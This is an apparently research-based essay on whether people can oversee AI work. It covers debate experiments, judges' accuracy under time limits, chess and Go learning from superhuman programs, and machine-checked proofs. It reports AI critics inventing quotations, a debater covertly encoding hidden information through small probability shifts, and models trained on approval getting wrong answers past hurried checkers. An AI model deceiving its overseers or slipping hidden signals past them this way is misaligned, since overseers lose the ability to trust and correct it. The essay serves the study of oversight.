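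They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first debater reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger judge had reached with one criticism. This is some evidence that extra rounds can make up for a weaker judge, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

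In another test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, as given by the answer key. The critic made slow progress, but when they had the same kind of model give the verdict itself, it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones quite well. Finding a flaw and getting a weaker judge to accept it are evidently different skills, and the debate theorems assume that convincing the judge is easy once the dispute is small enough.

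At least one study has tested prover-estimator debate with trained language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used long reading tasks with checkable answers and found misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Even in a debate that always ends in the right verdict, Alice has some freedom to choose which evidence she uses. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this mathematically, without training any models. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is, but she chooses evidence that also suggests poor maintenance is to blame, even though the cause was not part of the question.

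Their formal model uses the 2023 protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and the rules allow small errors. She can shift every probability slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact. In the least sensitive case the protocol covers, shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points have almost no effect on who wins. But the information revealed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. If we ignore a constant factor, about six million steps with shifts of that size would be enough to reveal much of the hidden fact.

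Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over a series of recent steps as well as the error at a single step. Averaging over 10,000 steps would let him catch shifts about 100 times smaller. The judge would then have to audit the whole series, which would use up some of the time that debate was supposed to save.

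## Whether people judge better when they have more time

People still have to make some of the judgements, however a debate or a tree of helpers divides up the work. Experiments that vary the judges' time could show whether their error rate would fall close to zero with more time or level off at a higher rate, but there are few of them. Most studies give every judge the same amount of time or just record how long people took. In the experiments that do vary it, 30 minutes is a relatively long limit.

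### From a quarter of a second to half an hour

More time helps people find lung cancers on chest X-rays, but they miss some however long they look. In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The observers had a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. They noticed the obvious cancers almost every time, even in a quarter of a second. They missed more cancers in one second than in four. With unlimited time, they did about as well as in four seconds and still missed some of the subtle cancers.

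Five radiologists made major misses in 16 of 60 cases when they read abdominal CT scans at about twice their usual speed, compared with 6 of 60 at their normal speed. None of them read at half speed, so the study doesn't show whether extra time would have reduced the misses further.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested people who had already seen an AI's answer. In the experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers trained them on 15 examples and told them the AI was 85% accurate, far above its true accuracy. Each person then judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and couldn't move on early. For eight of the students, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with a wrong one. People rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

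The AI's predictions were also wrong for seven of the other 28 students, without any tampering. People rejected only about 10% of those 28 predictions, whatever the time limit. Extra seconds helped them catch errors they knew enough to recognize, but did not noticeably help them catch other errors.

Hurried people also tend to rely on an AI more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which people estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. On a scale where 1 means following the AI's advice completely, the average rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, while people's confidence hardly changed. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people 20 minutes of logic puzzles. When each puzzle had a timer, people followed wrong advice more often if they saw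 it before making their own decision. This difference did not appear without the timer.

In the longest and most recent of these experiments, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering a settlement. People read seven documents, some unreliable, and wrote an essay on whether to accept. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and some could use an AI chatbot for all or part of that time. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for assessing how far to trust them, and lost points for errors and repetition.

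| When the chatbot was available | Average score after 10 minutes | Average score after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |

People who began on their own gained a great deal from the extra 20 minutes, while those who began with the chatbot gained little. This difference in gains is reliable, though the gaps between the 30-minute scores are too small to be sure of individually. With more time, people who began with the chatbot saw more arguments but added hardly any of their own.

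Writing an essay is only loosely related to checking, but Zhi and colleagues also gave people a task closer to it, asking them afterwards whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong. Without the chatbot, the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 58% with more time, counting "I don't know" as wrong. The share of documents whose trustworthiness people rated correctly rose from 35% to 44%, so they still misjudged more than half. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so 30 minutes was more than most would have chosen to spend.

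More time also didn't make people's arguments more balanced. Without the chatbot, the average gap between the number of arguments on each side grew from 2.5 to 4.4, at least as fast as the total number of arguments. People used the extra time mostly to find more reasons for the side they already favored. Those who got the chatbot in the last ten minutes of the half hour wrote about as many arguments as those without it, but the gap was smaller, at 3.4.

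### Why records of time mislead

A cheaper kind of study lets people take as long as they like, then checks whether those who took longer did better. The results are mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI's annotations of ten tables. Their total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but people who spent longer on the annotation itself were more accurate and left fewer errors uncorrected. When tables were compared instead of people, leaving out two unusual tables, accuracy was slightly lower on the tables that took longer, perhaps because they were harder.

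Radiology has the same problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of 27 CT reports that contained errors with reports that didn't. The reports with errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average and the others 25.0. But individual times varied so much that a comparison of this size could easily miss a difference of five minutes. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that speed is harmless, and the experiment at double speed contradicts that conclusion.

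People who work at their own pace also choose when to stop, and this can create what looks like an error floor. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reviewer still hasn't found it after V minutes is

e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. This chance shrinks towards zero, so the reviewer has no floor at all. But minutes are costly, and a sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save. If an error costs c minutes to deal with later and R minutes to fix now, the share of drafts that go out with an error is then κ/(c − R).

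Suppose κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10:

| Share of AI drafts with an error | Minutes spent checking | Share that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

Reviewers could get below the 0.85% in the last column, but it isn't worth it to them. They stop too soon if they overestimate the AI. For example, a reviewer who thinks that 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10% will check for 0.8 minutes and let through 8.5%.

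Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Some of the errors people make with "unlimited" time could have the same cause. The observers in the X-ray experiment decided for themselves when they had looked long enough.

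### Looking straight at the mistake

Eye trackers can help separate people who stopped searching too early from people who saw the problem and didn't recognize it. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes an experiment in which 13 readers searched CT scans for 157 lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. They spent a little over three minutes on average and looked closely at only 27% of the lung tissue. Each reader's gaze came close to between 86 and 143 of the nodules, and readers recognized between 47% and 83% of those.

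The reader with the best recognition rate looked near 124 of the 157 nodules and identified 103, so 54 went unreported. If this reader had searched all of the lung tissue with the same success rate, the number of misses would have fallen to about 27. More searching would therefore have removed about half the misses, but not the rest unless longer looks also made the nodules easier to recognize. In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan similarly found that radiologists reading chest X-rays had looked at most of the nodules, including ones they failed to report.

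Journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 test in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, who found only about three of the nine major errors in each test paper.

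These reviewers set their own pace, so they may have missed errors because they rushed. But according to the non-profit ASAPbio, training in the same trial helped them find more major errors without changing how long they took, which suggests that rushing wasn't the only cause. The benefit was gone six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

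Adding a second reviewer may help more than giving the first one more time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Only 26% of the points that one human reviewer raised also came up in another's review. A single AI reviewer covered 27%, and about a quarter of its points had no human counterpart. Not every point is a real error, though. AI reviewers also resembled one another much more than human reviewers did, so a panel of AI reviewers would add less variety than a panel of people.

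Programmers are usually advised to review code slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied programmers reviewing their own work in a training course and found that those who read 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. At that speed, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read the million new lines in Bun and could still miss nearly half of the bugs. But the programmers chose their own speeds, so those who read slowly may have been better reviewers at any speed.

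*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer based on Claude Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a code change, and 64% of those discovered only afterwards. The paper estimates that people and the AI together would catch 82%. This is the average of 100% for the first group, which people had caught by definition, and 64% for the second, so it depends on giving both groups equal weight. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. But the 64% shows that many of the bugs people missed could be found from the code.

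Expertise doesn't guarantee a thorough search either. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares how many errors AI researchers, students and medical experts found in AI answers to medical questions. The AI researchers found 37% of the errors identified in a later ruling by medical experts, the students found 22%, and the medical experts in the first round found only 12%. Each group had only six to eight members, so a few careless people could account for much of the difference.

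### Twenty minutes of research

Most experiments on overseeing AI have given every judge the same amount of time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave judges more time than most experiments have. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the freelancers knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The freelancers reported their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got six questions to look into that the AI had written to help them check its answer.

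GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers did about 1,700 hours of research in total, and their final judgments were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they had the AI's research questions. This was no more accurate than accepting every GPT-4 answer without reading it.

The research helped somewhat. On average, people still moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, but less strongly than when it was right. Many treated finding no contradiction as support for the AI. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

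Judges might have done better with more than 20 minutes. On the items the AI had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and many would have taken a long time to pursue. But a judge who counts every fruitless search as evidence for the AI could become more certain of a wrong answer with each extra hour.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more hopeful result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and people did best when they sent none. This fits a simple strategy of answering the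 question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. It doesn't mean that the conversations did harm, because hard questions probably prompt more messages.

This strategy can produce high scores without catching any of the model's mistakes. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and defers to a model that gets 75% of the others right will score 85%. The advantage disappears once the model can answer every question that the person can. In Bowman and colleagues' other task, people had five minutes to answer questions about stories, which wasn't long enough to read them. The number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy in that task.

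Parrish and colleagues (2022) used similar questions with a time limit and found that short arguments for each side did not help people answer them. In a later experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for debate. But the advisers in these comparisons argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted them would have been right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method beat judges who simply saw a leading model's own best answer.

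GPQA is a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes on each question, with full access to the web, and got 34% right, while experts in the field got 65% (Rein et al., 2023). Half an hour of searching couldn't replace years of training, but nobody tested what a month of study would do.

Time limits matter more if the AI has learned to produce work that passes a quick check. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to check an AI's answers. After the AI had been trained on human approval, people accepted its wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming questions. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check when they had little time. Neither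 result shows whether people would have done better if they had been given a day.

A time limit can also corrupt the data that researchers use to measure errors. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), two annotators had a limited time to check borderline cases of an AI's reasoning. If they found no error before time ran out, the reasoning counted as correct, even if it contained a mistake that would have taken longer to find.

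### AI help changes how long people take

AI assistance can make people both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI tool helped people check whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded. Across 204 cases, their accuracy rose by 6% and their time fell by more than 25%. The tool did some of the searching for them, which suggests that searching had taken up much of their time.

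*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check facts. Every form of AI help made them slower, but plain search results slowed them most, probably because there was more to read. A cash bonus for good work also slowed them. If people who get help also take longer, an experiment that doesn't control the time can't show whether the help or the extra time improved their verdicts.

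*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) makes a rough attempt to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of AI help. Five reviewers checked AI-made video ads for scenes that showed the product wrongly. A typical review took 4.1 minutes with an AI's findings on the screen and 2.9 minutes without. With the findings, the majority marked 65% of scenes as wrong. In unaided reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers marked only 35%, so the extra time doesn't explain the gap. But reviewers may have accepted some of the AI's false alarms, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first is based on majority verdicts and the second is an average over individual reviewers.

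### Which judgements more hours would improve

Extra time is most likely to help when the judge would recognize a fault on seeing it but hasn't reached it yet. Much code review is like this, and so is reading a long scan or a draft law. The gains should level off once the judge has checked everything carefully. After that, having someone else review the work is probably a better use of time than having the same judge review it again.

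The GPQA and freelancer results suggest that judges outside the field gain much less from the first half hour. They might improve later, since learning a field such as surgery takes far longer than 20 minutes. Even a few more seconds can help a judge who has already seen a confident answer from an AI, but the essay experiment suggests that people use a longer period better if they form a view first.

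There is very little data on how judgment changes with time when the work has no agreed standard of success. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) records how long seven people took to compare pairs of short stories. The fastest typically spent under two minutes on a pair, and the slowest about seven. Leaving out the fastest changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower readers. This is mildly reassuring about quick readers, but it can't show that either group judged well because the comparisons had no correct answers.

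### The missing experiment

Shlegeris claims that people would eventually understand almost any single AI action. Testing this requires giving people days or weeks, and no published experiment seems to have done so with randomly chosen time limits.

A good version of this experiment would give every group the same difficult AI outputs and randomly assign each judge ten minutes, two hours, two days or two weeks. Half of the judges would be experts, and half of the experts and half of the non-experts would have AI help, making 16 combinations. The limits should count only working time, and judges should have to use all of it, because otherwise the two-week group may stop on the first afternoon. Each judge should get only one time limit, because Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked under time pressure kept behaving much the same way after the pressure ended.

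The faults in the outputs should be known but hard to find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting point. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the faulty ones. About half of the outputs should be sound, so that judges can't succeed by rejecting everything. Judges should also have to identify the fault, because someone who rejects a bad proof for the wrong reason hasn't verified it. The AI help should sometimes come from a model trying to defend a faulty output.

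Different limits would produce different curves:

| What holds the judges back | Experts' error rate | Non-experts' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time to search | keeps falling as they get longer | keeps falling, perhaps more slowly |
| Knowledge they could acquire | falls early | stays flat, then falls once they have learned enough |
| Ideas that neither group can learn in two weeks | levels off | levels off |
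| A bias that both groups share | levels off | levels off |

To tell the last two rows apart, the judges would also have to explain the work to an examiner.

With 100 verdicts in each combination, the judges would work for about 39,000 hours, or roughly 20 years for one person. At $100 an hour, they would cost $3.9 million. An error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a floor of 20% from one near zero but barely enough to distinguish it from 10%. Two weeks is also far less than the years of study that optimists about human understanding have in mind, so if the non-experts' curve were still flat at that point, the optimists could reasonably ask for more time.

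## How far people can follow systems stronger than themselves

Professional chess and Go players have studied systems stronger than themselves for years, far longer than any experiment on judging AI work has lasted. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s. The turning point in Go came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. If players can learn the ideas behind these systems' play, people can understand at least some superhuman work, and those who can't follow it yet may only need more study.

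### Thirteen ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess purely by playing against itself, so its play may draw on ideas that no person has had. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) describes an attempt to find such ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title.

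They began with positions on which AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself, since these probably involve ideas that it learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues compared the program's internal activity along the continuation it rated best with its activity along worse ones. They looked for a simple pattern that was stronger at every step of the best line, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept. The candidates then had to pass two filters:

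1. The concept had to be teachable to a machine. An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained on some of those examples and then faced others it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. The concept had to be new. Schut and colleagues checked whether they could reconstruct the pattern more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

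Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

In one surviving example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defenses around Black's king, so the detour had a purpose even though it looks pointless. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by textbook standards. White came out better because the pawn had advanced, and would have been losing if it had stayed on its original square.

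Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
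| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which seems too small, because results this varied imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is probably more than luck.

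The evidence that the players learned the particular concepts is weaker. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from realizing that the answers would be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

The result still counts against the view that superhuman ideas are generally beyond people. Some of the best players in the world missed these moves, saw a few examples and then found similar ones. Their study time was fixed, and Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might have produced deeper insights. But what the players learned is hard to put into words, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the example puzzles for a single concept have in common. A grandmaster may be able to use an idea without explaining it, and a judge who had learned this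 way might struggle in an examination.

### What the filter leaves out

The grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker program had been able to learn from examples, so their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They never saw the ideas that were too intricate for that program, and those ideas matter most to the argument about missing concepts.

But the 97.6% doesn't measure how much is beyond people. Many of the discarded patterns may have been familiar ideas, or have applied to only one position. A person who can ask questions might easily learn an idea that a weak program can't learn from examples. The search was also limited to concepts that appear as a single direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, and Schut and colleagues accept that the program may represent others in more complicated ways.

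Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give some reason to think that much of a chess program's knowledge is unfamiliar to people. They looked for human concepts, such as control of the center, inside a program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but only 50–65% in the later ones. This shows that the later stages don't organize chess as people do, though people might still be able to learn the program's way of organizing it.

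### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go offers a larger test, because a whole profession started learning from superhuman programs at about the same time. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move in each position, then estimated the chance of winning after each move:

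quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. They studied only the first 60 moves, so they subtracted that move's number from 60. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 scored 50, and one with it at move 25 scored 35.

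The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016, and players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside known sequences was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.6 points.

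The players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, since memorizing the machine's opening moves can't account for all of their improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations did too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that the player has never seen.

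Go players probably improved by learning from AI programs. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, reports that players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also describes work by Choi and colleagues in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points, within two years of a free program's release. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

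The levelling off resembles an error floor, but it is an average over people with limited hours and old habits. Younger players gained more, which suggests that players who grow up with these programs could improve further. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) notes that no human player has had a rating above 3,900 on the Elo scale, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Taken literally, this 1,285-point gap means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The true figure is uncertain because the program earned its rating against other programs.

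Judging someone else's move is easier than playing well, so a player this far behind might still be able to check much of the machine's work. Neither the Go study nor the AlphaZero experiment directly measured how much such a player can check.

### Days for every move

A player who can't learn from a machine can still think for longer. Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, but today it rarely shows how much the extra time helps, because the main international federation lets players consult chess engines in most events. Games in those events show how well a person works with an engine.

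The useful evidence would come from games people played by post before strong engines existed. Researchers could use a modern engine to estimate how much each move worsened the player's position, then compare the same players' errors in postal and tournament games. *Time and Difficulty*, a set of slides on predicting decisions, already uses engine values as an objective measure of how good each legal move is.

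Days of thought should certainly help with searching. A postal player can move the pieces on a board, write down variations and look up old games, which should prevent most simple oversights. It is less clear that days help the player judge which side is better at the end of a variation. Someone who is sure that a queen is worth more than a bishop and a knight could analyze AlphaZero's bishop move for three days and reject the queen sacrifice every time they reached it.

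Even if more thinking always helped, the time required could be impractically long. Suppose that each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points to a player's rating, a made-up figure. Going from three minutes a move to three days would then add about 525 points. Closing the 1,285-point gap in Go would take about 300 years per move.

### Advisers who want you to lose

A judge of AI work may also have to choose between conflicting advice from systems that understand the subject better. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed building chess programs that advise a player, some meant to help the player and others to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice. *Deception Chess*, a write-up by an organizer called Zane, describes a version with human advisers, one honest and two lying.

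In the first game, Alex, a player rated roughly 800–900, played a chess program that Zane estimated at 1,200–1,300. The advisers were rated about 1,500–1,600. The game took two and a half hours of the three allowed. Alex won, and the ratings suggest he would have won less than 10% of the time alone. But afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the lying advisers was the honest one.

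Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers. He says he could often see that a suggested move was good even when he would never have thought of it, and that this was much easier than finding moves himself. But suspicion also led everyone to reject an honest recommendation from Zane near the end. It was a simple way to win, but they distrusted it because it involved giving something up.

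The liars made mistakes too. One of them talked Alex out of the move the liar thought was best by inventing a danger to the queen. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved the game. The same adviser had planned to build Alex's trust and betray him later, but the computer opponent played so badly that the adviser never got the chance.

The second game ended in a loss. The player was a beginner, the advisers were rated about 1,900 on a popular chess site, and the limit was again three hours. On move 22 a liar suggested taking a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible mistake, but the player was worried about the clock and took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and the game soon afterwards, with almost an hour of the three left.

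Zane mainly blames the loss on a shortage of time, but the wider gap in skill probably mattered too. The advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they fell back on general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to defend his advice. With more time for that decision, the beginner might have saved the queen, but still wouldn't have been able to follow a long variation.

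Two games can't separate these explanations, and Zane never organized a third. The player, the opponent and the advisers all changed between games, and neither player played a game without advice for comparison. The beginner was confused about chess notation and didn't know that there were two liars. To reliably distinguish a 50% chance of winning from a 70% chance, researchers would need about 90 games with advice and 90 without. To measure the effect of time, they would also have to vary the time limit.

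### How success depends on the gap

Engels and colleagues played enough games between language models to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. They gave each model one rating as an overseer, G, and another as an opponent trying to get past oversight, H. The overseer's chance of winning is then

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, it is 9%.

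These ratings are for one particular game, so Engels and colleagues related them to general ability, using scores from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line with general ability beyond some threshold, and level off once the model plays so well that further intelligence makes no difference.

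In the debate game, two models argued opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and a third model picked the winner without seeing the source material. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions.

The 51.7% chance of success for a whole chain of overseers is much less encouraging, because a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. That estimate is for a gap of 400 points in general ability, but the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. Each set of questions had just 20 items. The debate trials with human judges are better evidence about people.

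### Trusting a move without understanding it

Games have an easy final test, because everyone can see who won. That is why people accept KataGo's evaluation of 70 years of professional play, and why a grandmaster can trust AlphaZero's bishop move before understanding it. Anyone who doubts the move can have the program play on from the same position a thousand times. Alex still won, even though he was wrong about which adviser to believe.

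The same test made the teaching possible, because it let Schut and colleagues produce new puzzles with trustworthy answers. The grandmasters could learn from these examples even though nobody could fully explain the concepts. Teaching a superhuman AI's ideas about safety research this way would require research problems with known answers. The experts in the TASTE study often couldn't agree on which of two proposals was better, so they would have trouble supplying those answers.

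The final test of some other work is slow or dangerous. A drastic plan like those Yudkowsky describes may get only one attempt. A stock market forecast is easier to check, and people could come to rely on Christiano's imaginary program much as chess players rely on an engine. They still wouldn't know what else the program had inferred about the world. Players rarely need to know that about an engine, because everything that matters in a chess position is on the board.

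## What machine-checked proofs leave for people to judge

Mathematicians can trust a proof that nobody understands yet if it is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. They don't need an outcome, like the end of a game, to confirm it. This is called a formal proof, and mathematicians' favorite language for writing one is Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, argues in *Breaking the Cycle of Uncertainty* (2025) that fear of mistakes holds mathematics back and that machine checking removes the guesswork.

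### Fixed rules and a small kernel

A proof in a journal leaves out most of its steps because readers can fill them in, but a Lean proof has to include every step, and each step has to follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. For instance, one rule lets a proof conclude Q once it contains both P and "if P then Q". To check a use of this rule, a program only has to compare symbols and confirm that the two Ps match, whatever P is about.

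Writing long proofs this way would be too tedious, so Lean comes with software that turns short commands, such as "simplify this expression", into full chains of steps. Bugs in that software do little harm, because its output goes to the kernel, a small program that rejects any step that breaks the rules. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, the kernel is the component that people have to trust. Someone who trusts it can accept a proof from a person or an AI they don't trust.

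A longer proof takes more work to check, and even a single line can require a long calculation. But none of this work takes insight, and the kernel checks the last step the same way as the first. A human referee may run out of time on a long proof or fail to understand it. The kernel avoids both problems, at least in checking whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

### Referees who ran out of energy

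Philosophers argued about proofs that nobody could read long before AI wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and see for themselves that it is right. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. He thought that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of proof to include a kind of experiment.

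Paul Teller (1980) replied in *Computer Proof* that this confuses what a proof is with how people check one. A proof that nobody can survey may still be a proof, and people just need another way to check it. That seems right, but in 1976 the other way was a program written only for the four-colour theorem, which few people had much reason to trust. Georges Gonthier addressed this in 2005 by putting the whole argument, including the computer's part, into a form that Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, could verify.

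In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid a grocer makes with oranges. The proof had about 300 pages and a large amount of computer code. Twelve referees checked it for about four years and were 99% certain that it was right, but they couldn't certify all of it, and the journal's editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. They mainly lacked time, since they could follow the strategy but couldn't recheck every calculation. Hales then organized a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014 after more than a decade of work.

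Formal proof was so laborious then that it took longer than the refereeing. AI has changed this. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now use it to verify their own results in Lean.

### A proof that nobody had time to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used, and he wrote in his announcement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and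 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted every step.

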